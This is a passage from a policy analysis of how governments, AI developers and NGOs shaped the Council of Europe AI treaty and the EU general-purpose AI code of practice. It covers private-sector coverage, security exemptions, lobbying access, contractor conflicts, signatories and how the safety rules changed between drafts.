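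| December 2023, Option C | Covered, but states need only address the risks "progressively" |
| Proposals before the last plenary, March 2024 | Some covered companies unless a state opted out |
| Final Article 3, March 2024 | States must address the risks, and declare whether they will do so by applying the treaty's obligations or by other measures |

The talks stalled at the meeting of 23–26 January 2024. According to the law firm Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024), the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. Akin describes all five as observers, but the United Kingdom is a member state and had a vote. The drafting group reached a compromise in March, at the end of the negotiations.

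### What states can choose under Article 3

Suppose a company sells software that ranks patients by how urgently they need treatment. The treaty applies in full if a public hospital uses the software or a private contractor runs it on the hospital's behalf. If a private clinic uses it for its own patients, the rules depend on what the state has declared.

A state may declare that it will apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors. These chapters contain nearly all the substantive obligations. The state would then have to ensure, for example, that a private clinic's patients have an effective remedy if the clinic's AI software violates their rights, and that someone assesses and reduces the risks the software poses to human rights.

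Alternatively, the state may take "other appropriate measures", but it must still address the risks from private companies in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. The explanatory report, an official commentary on the treaty, says that acknowledging the risks is not enough and that the state must adopt legislative, administrative or other measures. The treaty doesn't specify how much a state must do, so a government could plausibly argue that guidance and existing consumer law are sufficient.

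States may change their declarations at any time. They must also report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of the states that have joined, on what they have done about private companies. The first report is due within two years of joining, and further reports are due periodically after that. The conference can recommend changes, but its recommendations are not binding.

Whether Article 3 dilutes the treaty depends on the baseline. It is clearly weaker than Option A or the preparatory committee's position, because it turns a duty into a choice. It is arguably a little stricter than Option B, since states must now explain themselves in a declaration and in reports. It is also stricter than the reported American proposal, which would have let a state do nothing about private companies. Hoxtell treats the outcome as a win for the opt-in model, but credits the Commission with the requirement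 that states declare their approach.

Hoxtell also credits the EU's resistance with bringing government contractors under the treaty. This claim is less convincing, because the United States had accepted their inclusion from the beginning. American law already let the executive set terms for contractors.

### How the United States prevailed without a vote

The 27 EU countries have a majority of the Council of Europe's 46 votes, and the Commission coordinated them tightly. On a simple count, they could have outvoted the American-led group, in which only the United Kingdom had a vote. But the EU wanted the United States to sign the treaty and could not force it to do so by outvoting it.

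The Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, valued broad participation over an ambitious text with few signatories. A loose treaty also did them little harm at home, since the AI Act would regulate companies in the EU anyway. The United States could refuse to sign without losing much, which gave it leverage over the text. Developers later had similar leverage over the EU code of practice, which also depended on signatures.

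### Did companies lobby for the limit?

The recorded push to limit the treaty's reach came from governments. Hoxtell attributes the American position to domestic law. Congress was still debating whether to regulate AI, so the Biden administration could promise only what existing law and executive orders allowed, which was mostly control over the government's own use of AI. Neither Hoxtell's study nor Ævarsdóttir's report links the American position to company lobbying, nor do the passages they quote from NGOs' letters. Without a documented demand from companies, this evidence is not enough to attribute the narrowing of Article 3 to them.

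The legal explanation is incomplete. It explains why the United States could not accept binding rules for its own companies, but the country could also have avoided those rules by opting out. NGOs made this point in a letter to US Secretary of State Antony Blinken. They wrote that if the State Department was worried about a conflict with American law, it should take an exception for the United States and not ask every other country "to sacrifice safeguards they are prepared to establish".

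According to Hoxtell, the final text spared the US government the embarrassment of openly exempting companies from a human rights treaty. A government could want to avoid that embarrassment without encouragement from industry, but companies may also have encouraged US officials in Washington, outside the record of the talks.

The companies' known demands were milder. They asked for consistency with the AI Act and with the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. They also wanted a clear and narrow definition of AI, and different responsibilities for the companies that develop a system and those that use it. The December 2023 draft uses the OECD's definition almost word for word. But many of the negotiating governments had already agreed to that definition in the OECD, so they had their own reason to reuse it.

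A company representative, a government negotiator and a member of the committee's bureau all gave Hoxtell much the same explanation, that companies said little because they realised early on that the treaty would not burden them. American firms expected no new rules from it, and European firms would be subject to the AI Act regardless. Company attendance fell after July 2023, before the hardest bargaining over Article 3, which supports this explanation. But companies might also have stayed away because they knew that the US government was already arguing for the result they preferred. Hoxtell interviewed only one company representative, so the evidence cannot rule this out.

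### National security

The United States and the EU swapped roles on national security. American officials wanted the treaty to cover it. They expected that governments with poor human rights records might one day want to join, and thought a duty to respect rights in security work would keep such governments out. The Commission could not agree because EU countries regard national security as their own responsibility. They had insisted on excluding it from the AI Act and gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty.

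The December 2023 draft also had several options for national security. The strictest would have let a state restrict the treaty's application only where this was "necessary to protect essential national security interests". Another would have excused states from applying the treaty to essential security interests if their activities complied with international law and respected democratic institutions.

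The final Article 3 resembles the second of these options, but it drops the word "essential" and replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". The earlier wording set a condition that a government could fail to meet, whereas the final wording reads more like an assumption that governments will behave lawfully. States must report on private companies but not on their own use of the exemption. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, and it excludes national defence altogether.

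Hoxtell counts the reference to international law and democratic institutions as a victory for civil society. It is at best a small one, since all the December options already referred to international law and one also mentioned democratic institutions. NGOs may have helped to add this wording earlier or to keep it in, but they had asked that there be no blanket exemption.

None of these sources describes companies as taking part in this dispute. The exemption could still benefit companies that sell AI to intelligence agencies or armed forces, because it excludes such work from the treaty even when a company does it for a public authority.

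### What NGOs asked for and what they got

NGOs set out their demands in joint letters in July 2023 and March 2024. In April 2024, Ævarsdóttir collected the main criticisms of the finished draft in her report for the Assembly.

| Demand | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A place in the drafting group | Lost; observers could comment in writing and speak in plenary |
| Equal coverage of public bodies and companies | Mostly lost; each state chooses how to deal with companies but must report on it |
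| No blanket exemption for national security or defence | Lost |
| Mandatory, public impact assessments for public-sector and high-risk systems | Partly won; Article 16 requires states to have risks identified, assessed and reduced |
| Clear criteria for banning unacceptable uses | Lost; states need only "assess the need" for a ban |
| Effective redress and independent oversight | Partly won; people can complain, and states must set up or name oversight bodies |

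The impact assessments are the most important gain for safety. Hoxtell attributes them to civil society, citing an NGO representative who had an obvious interest in the claim. But a government negotiator said that NGOs' arguments had changed governments' positions and some of the treaty's language. This is better evidence because officials have less reason to give NGOs credit. The Commission also wanted duties proportionate to risk, in line with the AI Act, so NGOs were probably one of several causes.

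NGOs had more success with the explanatory report. For example, it mentions environmental impact assessments, which the EU also supported. The report does not bind states, but the European Court of Human Rights could consult it when interpreting the treaty.

Several safety provisions that NGOs supported were in the December 2023 draft and had gone by March:

- The draft required states to put in place mechanisms for a moratorium or ban on uses incompatible with human rights. The final text requires them only to assess whether they need one.
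- An article on protecting whistleblowers disappeared, although the governments had not fully agreed on it in December. The explanatory report now mentions whistleblowers in its comments on transparency.
- An article on preserving health and, in brackets, the environment also disappeared. The preamble still refers to both.
- The clause on procedural safeguards no longer refers to human review of decisions, which the explanatory report gives as an example.

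Governments weakened the clause on bans, turning a duty to act into a duty to consider acting. They made this and other changes after the December draft, in a group without companies or NGOs, and the published drafts do not show who asked for them.

In a statement at the final plenary, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, also criticised phrases such as "seek to ensure" and "where appropriate". Such qualifiers weaken a clause much as "should" does in a technical standard. Ævarsdóttir largely agreed.

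The draft opinion that Ævarsdóttir's committee put to the Assembly contained 11 amendments. They would have restored the protection of whistleblowers, given national oversight bodies powers to investigate, and let states restrict the treaty for security or defence only where necessary. Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the compromise on private companies, so she did not try to amend that clause. She instead called on member states to apply the treaty in full to companies when ratifying it. The Council of Europe's foreign ministers adopted the treaty on 17 May 2024 with the security exemption intact.

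### What the treaty means for frontier developers

The treaty's definition of AI is broad enough to include frontier models, though no provision deals with them specifically. A state that applies the treaty to private actors would therefore have to make sure that the risks from frontier developers' systems are assessed and reduced. But the treaty is about risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which easily include election manipulation but only indirectly include a model helping someone build a weapon or escaping its developer's control.

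The treaty also excludes research and development, unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This could exclude much of the work on an unreleased model. NGOs wanted clear obligations from the earliest stages of research, but governments broadly resisted such obligations, fearing they would stifle innovation. Companies would have welcomed the exclusion, though Hoxtell does not report that they asked for it.

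### Signatures, ratifications and declarations

By late October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, according to the Dutch government's Treaty Database (*Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). They include the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel, the five governments that had threatened not to sign. The EU, the only signatory to have ratified the treaty by then, did so on 15 May 2026 at a Council of Europe ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

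Three signatories have made declarations about private companies under Article 3. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to them, and Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will apply the obligations by implementing the AI Act, so the treaty adds little to what companies in the EU already have to do. Weakening the Act would also weaken the EU's commitment, and lawmakers postponed the Act's high-risk duties two months after the EU ratified. The other signatories have until ratification to declare their choice.

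Hoxtell thinks the United States is highly unlikely to ratify the treaty under the Trump administration. If Hoxtell is right, the other governments loosened Article 3 for a country that may never be bound by it. However, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom also wanted the looser text and could still ratify.

The treaty was not yet in force in early December 2026. It needs at least four more ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU does not count towards those three because it is not a member. No EU country has signed separately, and unless one does, the three must come from members outside the EU, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine or the United Kingdom.

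## How AI developers gained access and bargaining power over the EU code of practice

AI developers had closer access to the drafters of the EU code of practice than other participants did, and each company could also threaten not to sign it. In the treaty talks, governments rather than companies could make that threat, and the United States used it to loosen Article 3.

The AI Office called for participants on 30 July 2024 and opened the process on 30 September with an online plenary for everyone involved. The European Commission's account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with the assessment of systemic risk, technical measures to reduce it, and its governance. Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs, chosen by the AI Office from those who had expressed interest, led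 the groups. Each group was due to meet three times after the opening plenary, and participants had two weeks to follow up in writing.

### What a developer and an NGO could do in each round

| Stage | Developer of general-purpose models | NGO |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first draft, autumn 2024 | Consultation, opening plenary, workshop with the chairs | Consultation, opening plenary |
| After each draft, November 2024 to March 2025 | Working groups, written comments, further workshops with the chairs | Working groups, written comments, and a single civil society workshop after the third draft |
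| Final drafting, April to July 2025 | For some, reportedly, private meetings and a view of the latest text | No reported equivalent |

The first workshop for developers took place on 23 October 2024, before the chairs had published a draft. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs would ask guiding questions, for instance about the companies' answers to the recent consultation. NGOs could also answer the consultation, but they had no such meeting to explain their answers.

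In January and March 2025, the Commission scheduled the working group meetings a week before the developers' workshops. Developers could therefore respond to what NGOs and rightsholders had said without those groups hearing the response. The AI Office had promised all participants high-level minutes of the workshops, but sources told Corporate Europe Observatory in spring 2025 that it had not distributed them. NGOs had to rely on the summary plenary that followed each round.

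The AI Office kept tight control of the working group meetings. Participants submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online polling tool, and voted for the ones they liked. Officials normally took the ten most popular, although sources said they sometimes sidestepped controversial ones. Participants had no chat function and could not unmute themselves, so most could only react to speakers with emojis. According to the Commission, participants could comment during meetings. Both descriptions may be accurate, because people could apply for a speaking slot. However, the deadline sometimes passed before the document under discussion was released.

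Voting on questions favors groups that coordinate, and participants found it hard to coordinate without a full list of who was taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a list and did not get one. She wrote down every name she saw on the screen and looked people up afterwards to find possible allies.

NGOs had long asked for a workshop of their own, but they got one only after the third draft. According to Dinah van der Geest of the rights organisation Article 19, the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

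### Google's complaint and the Commission's reasons

In a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, Google also complained that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Google was right about the numbers. The Observatory reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations, and that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the developers' workshops. This implies that a little over 30 developers were invited, fewer than one in ten of the organisations involved.

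The developers were outnumbered, but this did little to weaken their influence because participants never voted. They needed to persuade the chairs, and a company in a workshop with about 30 others had a far better chance of doing so than an NGO among hundreds of muted attendees. Large companies could also follow every document, while many NGOs relied on one or two people for the whole process.

The Commission justified the separate workshops by pointing to Article 56 of the AI Act, under which developers are the code's main addressees. This is a reasonable argument for consulting developers closely, since they would have to carry out the measures, but a weaker one for leaving the NGOs' workshop until the end. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise in which the Commission included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave developers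 direct access in return.

Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* reports that a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, later denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels". Whether the arrangement was favouritism is a matter of judgement, but the claim about channels is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement of workshops for developers.

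The workshops took place under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule presumably let developers speak more freely in front of competitors. It also prevents outsiders from tracing a later change in the text to a demand that one company made in a workshop.

### The contractors and the complaint to the Ombudsman

The AI Office hired three organisations to support the drafting: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the contractors managed relations with participants, handled external communications and collected questions for meetings. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafting. Their work on the comments gave them the most scope to affect the text, because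 a chair who works from a summary depends on whoever wrote it. The Observatory did not identify any comment that the contractors had omitted or distorted.

Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to model developers. Microsoft selected Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was working on the code. Accenture, a consultancy that describes itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought Intellera in April 2024. CEPS's corporate members included Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business. Corporate members pay between €15,000 and €30,000 a year and can contribute to CEPS's research priorities.

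According to earlier reporting, none of Wavestone's clients developed general-purpose models. That could be literally true if the French companies that adopt Copilot pay Wavestone, rather than Microsoft doing so. But a consultancy that earns money by helping firms adopt Microsoft's product still has an interest in how the EU regulates the model behind it.

EU financial rules require the Commission to reject a contractor whose conflicting interests could prevent it from working impartially. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management at the University of Vaasa, told the Observatory that business ties are not automatically such a conflict. He asked whether the contractors had declared the ties and whether the Commission had checked them. Wavestone would not say which tasks the consortium performed, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

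The Commission did not answer the campaigners' follow-up questions either, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Observatory and LobbyControl therefore turned to the European Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a direct commercial interest in the rules and that the Commission should have rejected both companies. Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* notes a precedent from 2020, when the Ombudsman warned about awarding policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned.

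The Ombudsman does not appear to have published an outcome. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* does not list the complaint among its main cases on integrity and contracts. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three open inquiries about AI that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, described in spring 2026, and none is about the contractors. One concerns gaps between the code and the AI Act, including on energy consumption. That inquiry seems to have begun with a complaint from a member of the European Parliament, described in the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*.

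The Ombudsman's office handled 1,241 new complaints within its mandate in 2025 and opened 480 inquiries based on complaints. Many complaints never lead to an inquiry, so the silence is not evidence that the Ombudsman found the contractors' ties acceptable.

### What a signature was worth

A company that doesn't sign the code must still comply with the AI Act, but it doesn't get the easier way to prove compliance that signatories have. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, argued that complying without the code would take extensive effort, because a company would have to show that its own methods were as effective as the code's. They also predicted that American courts would treat a refusal to sign as an indication of negligence if a model caused harm. That could make refusal expensive for an American company even outside Europe, but it depends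 on courts accepting a voluntary European code as a measure of reasonable care.

A developer weighs these benefits against the cost of following the code. Suppose the code would cost a developer €5 million a year more than its own method of compliance, and easier proof of compliance is worth €3 million a year to it. The developer will not sign. If the drafters remove a clause that accounts for €2.5 million of the cost, it will. Another developer, for which easier proof is worth €6 million a year, would sign either version, but it can still threaten to refuse in the hope of a cheaper code. The drafters do not know these figures, so they cannot easily tell whether a developer that threatens to refuse would actually do so.

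The drafters had good reason to take it seriously when companies threatened not to sign. A civil society representative told the Observatory that the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources" if the main developers did not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that some people in the EU had made the signatures of large technology companies "the currency of the Code's success". They thought this let companies dilute the text by threatening to refuse.

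NGOs could also walk out, but they gained little from it. Drafting continued after Reporters Without Borders left. Other NGOs stayed because they feared the minimum requirements would fall further without them, though one representative worried that staying let the AI Office present the result as having NGO approval.

In a confidential paper from early 2025, Meta called the code's second draft "regulatory overreach", and its top lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on its participation. About a week after the two companies criticised the code, the responsible EU commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised at a February summit in Paris that it would not create "any extra burden". The third draft, published on 11 March, weakened several provisions.

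Events happened in the order one would expect if the threats worked, but the Commission might have wanted a lighter code even without them. It had already committed to cutting regulation for the sake of competitiveness and had dropped a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Virkkunen also did not write the text, and a political promise does not show why the chairs changed a particular clause.

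Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out that, instead of collecting signatures, the Commission could adopt the code without the companies' agreement, perhaps in a stricter version, and so make it the official measure of compliance. This option would have considerably weakened developers' threat to refuse to sign, provided they believed the Commission would use it. The July 2026 amendment removed this option, so the Commission will depend even more on developers' consent if it revises the code.

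### Pressure from the US government

The US government also supported American companies. At the Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI. The same month, the Trump administration threatened tariffs in response to foreign taxes and fines on large technology companies.

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code, and a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving it. According to press reports cited by the Observatory, the Mission called the code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause implementation of the AI Act. The third draft was already out and the last round of written comments had closed, so the letter cannot explain the changes in that draft, though it could have influenced the final text.

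The Observatory concluded that technology companies had "successfully weaponised" the US government. Its evidence shows that companies and the government made similar arguments at about the same time. The companies may well have prompted the letter, but the evidence does not show that they did. The administration had also already publicly opposed European digital rules for reasons of its own.

Despite the demand for a pause, the Commission said in July 2025 that it would not delay enforcement, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August as planned.

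### Who saw the final text first

Participants sent their last comments at the end of March 2025, and the chairs then worked in private. The AI Act's deadline of 2 May passed without a code. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati reported that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version.

Their report deserves some weight because Nemitz had been a director at the Commission and retired only that year. However, their article is an opinion piece that names none of the favoured companies and cites no documents. Oueslati works for The Future Society, an AI governance organisation.

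After publication, a group of MEPs made a similar complaint in a letter to the Commission, which Andrews quotes in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They wrote that "most providers reportedly received the full text of the final draft", while Parliament had no say over significant late changes. The two accounts differ on whether a few American companies or most developers saw the text, and both could come from the same rumour. The MEPs' word "reportedly" suggests they had no direct proof.

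If the reports are accurate, the late access gave companies more influence than an extra workshop would have. A company that sees a nearly final text can name the clause that still keeps it from signing, and NGOs have no chance to respond. The MEPs alleged that last-minute changes had removed elements of public transparency and weakened risk assessment and mitigation.

MEPs also claimed late gains. Brando Benifei, who signed the letter and had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, said that MEPs had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. He added that developers had "obtained important concessions" and now had no excuse not to uphold the code. Virkkunen made a similar appeal, describing the code as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and aligned with their needs.

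### Who signed, and who stayed out

By the start of August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. They included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe had chosen the wrong course on AI. It had earlier argued publicly that the requirements went beyond the scope of the AI Act.

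Elon Musk's xAI announced on 31 July that it would sign only the code's chapter on safety and security, as Reuters reported in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The company said in a statement that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. xAI must use other means to show that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright requirements.

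The list has since shrunk, but it lost no frontier developers. In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* named 28 companies that had signed the whole code, including Anthropic. By September, the Commission's updated list had 21. Eight companies, including Accexible, Lawise and Virtuo Turing, were no longer on it, and AI Studio Delta had joined. The Commission did not explain the departures. Meta was still missing, and xAI had still signed only part of the code. The list also had no major Chinese developer and did not include Apple, which had been invited to the developers' workshops.

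The number of companies that signed the code is a poor measure of how widely its safety rules apply, because the safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The European Commission lets other companies sign that chapter voluntarily. Among American frontier developers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign.

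Meta's absence from the code has become more important since then. In October 2026 the company said that its new model, Muse Wonder, matched ChatGPT and Claude. Constantin (2026) noted in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta had not said whether it would publish the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, and that this decision would determine how the company files in Europe. The code's more detailed commitments do not bind Meta because it has not signed.

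Signing also gave companies a way to keep discussing with the regulator what the code requires in practice. The signatories have set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to help apply the code consistently.

### Did concessions buy signatures?

Meta complained loudly about the code and still refused to sign after the drafters changed the text in the developers' favor. Its refusal counts against the idea that the drafters secured signatures by making concessions. A large developer evidently could not get whatever it wanted by threatening to stay out, or Meta would have had a code it could accept.

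The drafters may instead have aimed to get most of the main developers to sign and accepted that one would not. This would fit a civil society representative's remark that the drafters wanted to give companies just enough to get them to sign. Persuading the last company could have required dropping clauses that Google and OpenAI were already prepared to accept.

It is also unclear whether Meta was ever bargaining. The Observatory describes Meta's threat as conditional on significant changes. Nemitz and Oueslati say that Meta simply announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign, which they take as evidence that the content had little to do with its decision. The concessions fell short of Meta's condition if it had set one, but if it had already decided, no concession could have changed the outcome and the drafters had no reason to offer one.

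Nemitz and Oueslati suggest that American companies that refused the code did so to signal support for their government. Later events give this some support. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed an AI accord at a White House dinner and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the EU code, attended the dinner but did not sign the American accord. Meta was apparently willing to back shared commitments when its own chief executive wrote them and the US president supported them. But the two documents also differ in substance, so the contrast does not prove that politics decided Meta's response to the code.

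Google's case is harder to interpret because it cast doubt on its participation and then signed. The concessions may have persuaded it, or it may have been bluffing. Nemitz and Oueslati describe a common pattern in which companies complain about rules and then comply. They write that Google once said it could not handle requests to remove personal information from search results, and now processes hundreds of thousands a year. Carmakers have often objected to lower emission limits and met them soon afterwards. Even after the concessions, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, called the code overly prescriptive when it was published, although it acknowledged that the safety measures had become more streamlined.

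The threats may also have had less to do with safety than with copyright. BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Someone at an AI governance non-profit told the Observatory that the industry had also resisted external evaluation and risk mitigation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". xAI's decision to sign only the safety chapter supports this reading. By July 2025, the company could accept the safety rules, either because it had never objected much to them or because the chairs had already softened them enough.

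## What changed in the code's safety rules from first draft to final text

Between November 2024 and July 2025, the chairs weakened several of the code's safety rules but tightened the one on external evaluation, which many developers wanted to keep voluntary. All three drafts are public, and in the second and third the chairs added notes explaining many of their changes. In some of these notes they cite company feedback as the reason, which is strong evidence that companies influenced those changes.

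The notes in the third draft are harder to use. In December 2024 the chairs wrote that model providers in particular worried about a shortage of qualified evaluators. In March 2025 they attributed the same worry to "stakeholders". A reader of only the later note could not tell that the worry had begun as a company objection.

### Four rules in four versions

The drafts are the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the final safety rules. Every version describes a framework, which is a company's general policy for managing severe risks, and a model report, which is the company's account of the risks of one model. The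 names of these two documents vary between versions.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Six, including "large-scale discrimination" | Five, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination" | Four, without discrimination; fundamental rights listed "for potential consideration" | The same four, plus any others found in a required search that covers fundamental rights |
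| External evaluation before release | "Sufficient independent expert testing" | Only if the developer cannot show that the model adds no risk, or lacks the expertise to assess it | For all identified systemic risks, with exemptions | For each systemic risk, with exemptions |
| Whistleblowers | Reporting channels and "appropriate" protections | The same, with the main duties from EU law spelled out | No retaliation against workers who inform the authorities | No retaliation, as one example of a healthy risk culture |
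| Public reporting | Publish frameworks and model reports, with redactions | Publish them "or similar documents" | Publish "where necessary" to assess and mitigate risk | Publish summaries where necessary, with exemptions for models no riskier than earlier ones |

### How discrimination left the list of mandatory risks

The first draft required signatories to treat six things as systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and large-scale discrimination. Most of the chapter depends on this list, because the developer has to analyse each listed risk, decide how much of it is acceptable, and reduce it if necessary.

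In the first draft, the discrimination item covered only discrimination that was both large-scale and illegal. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT 2024), a digital rights group, asked the chairs to drop both limits. It argued that "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect smaller minorities, whom the right against discrimination exists to protect, and that nobody yet knew how discrimination law applied to these models. The chairs kept both limits in the second draft and added that the item did not cover intentional misuse.

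They also described the risk as coming from "model propensities", meaning how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. Opponents could challenge this description because the AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities".

Corporate Europe Observatory found that Google and Microsoft lobbied on the discrimination item in nearly identical terms. The developers' joint paper also covered the item.

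The chairs removed discrimination from the main list of risks in March. In the third draft, non-discrimination appears on a secondary list, beside privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material. The chairs wrote that they had "sharpened" the main list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They called some of the omitted risks serious, but thought other parts of the AI Act and other laws, such as the General Data Protection Regulation, dealt with them better.

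The manipulation item in the first two drafts mentioned election interference, along with loss of trust in the media in the first and harm to public debate in the second. The third draft instead described the targeted distortion of people's behaviour, listed large-scale fraud among its examples, and no longer mentioned elections.

NGOs said that the third draft had made fundamental rights risks optional, which was fair in practice, although the operative clause was a little stricter. It required a developer to "additionally select" any other systemic risk it could reasonably foresee, if the risk was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. But the developer judged whether a risk met that condition, and the chairs' own note referred to additional risks that providers "may choose to assess and mitigate".

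It is less clear that Google and Microsoft caused the change, because there are at least two other plausible causes. The final text fully matches what companies wanted, but the chairs had already raised the option, and they did not credit anyone's feedback in their note. The AI Office had also questioned the list. In a box in the second draft, it wrote that the definition of systemic risk had to be the same for all providers, including those that did not sign, and that the list might belong in the Office's own guidelines.

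Not every company liked the shorter list, either. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, had criticised the selection of risks since the first draft. It repeated the criticism in *EU AI Act*, its comments on the third draft. It also welcomed a new procedure for updating the code, which it hoped would let companies concentrate on more immediate concerns.

The legal argument for removing discrimination is reasonable but not conclusive. A weak model can discriminate as badly as a strong one, so it is hard to call discrimination a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replied that Recital 110 of the Act refers to international approaches that treat harmful bias and discrimination as risks of these models. A recital helps to interpret an article but cannot override it. Still, the chairs had put discrimination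 on the list in December under the same legal definition, so the law evidently allowed either reading.

The argument that other laws cover discrimination has a practical weakness. If a recruitment tool discriminates because of its underlying model, the AI Act's postponed high-risk rules make the tool's provider responsible, but the provider often cannot retrain the model.

### Fundamental rights in the final text

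Civil society participants in the drafting responded to the third draft with a joint letter, which CDT (2025) published in March and 5Rights Foundation also published as *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025). They pointed out that the shorter list would weaken other provisions. External assessors would examine only the risks the developer had selected, and developers could withhold information about the other risks from European firms that build on their models. They also warned that the code would make a poor model for a future standard because it mentioned fundamental rights only for information.

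The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that took part in three of the working groups, also complained that the draft had downgraded fundamental rights. It added that providers would have to disclose only their contact details. Those were the only details the transparency section required providers to make public, but it still required them to document their models for the AI Office and for firms building on those models.

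The final text restored part of what the NGOs wanted. Every signatory must still assess the four risks of cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, but Samwald and colleagues added a requirement to search for others. A signatory must list the risks its model could pose, based on broad types of risk. *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a policy analysis by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, confirms that these types include risks to fundamental rights. When compiling the list, the signatory must consider past incidents, near misses, information about similar models and anything relevant from the AI Office or the Act's scientific panel. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic.

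Suppose a developer learns that its model ranks women's job applications below equally good ones from men. The second draft defined large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk, so the developer would have had to analyse it. The third draft would have let the developer decide at the outset that the problem was not specific to high-impact capabilities and analyse it no further. The final text requires the developer to list the risk, examine it and describe the process to the AI Office. If the developer still concludes that the risk is not systemic, it does not have to run further tests for that risk or bring in outside evaluators.

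The final text is stronger on discrimination than the third draft but weaker than the first two. It also restored a reference to democratic processes and fundamental rights in the definition of harmful manipulation. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin reasonably described the drafters as having "seesawed" on systemic risk.

The last of these changes went against the companies' demands, which makes it more likely that outside pressure had an effect. But EU legislators were also applying pressure. The NGOs' letter cited a press report from 25 March that legislators had raised "great concern" about the code, and MEPs also claimed credit for the provisions on fundamental rights. The NGOs meet most of the criteria for attribution, but we can't separate their influence from that of Parliament, which had more power over the Commission.

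### External evaluation became the default

The first draft gave signatories a broad but vague duty to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before deployment, for example by the AI Office and third-party evaluators. The chairs did not define "sufficient" and asked participants when such testing would be unnecessary or even counterproductive.

According to the chairs' note in the second draft, some participants wanted the commitment to be entirely voluntary, while others wanted mandatory testing before deployment. Providers in particular said that there were too few experienced evaluators, that outside testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and that it might become a system of prior approval.

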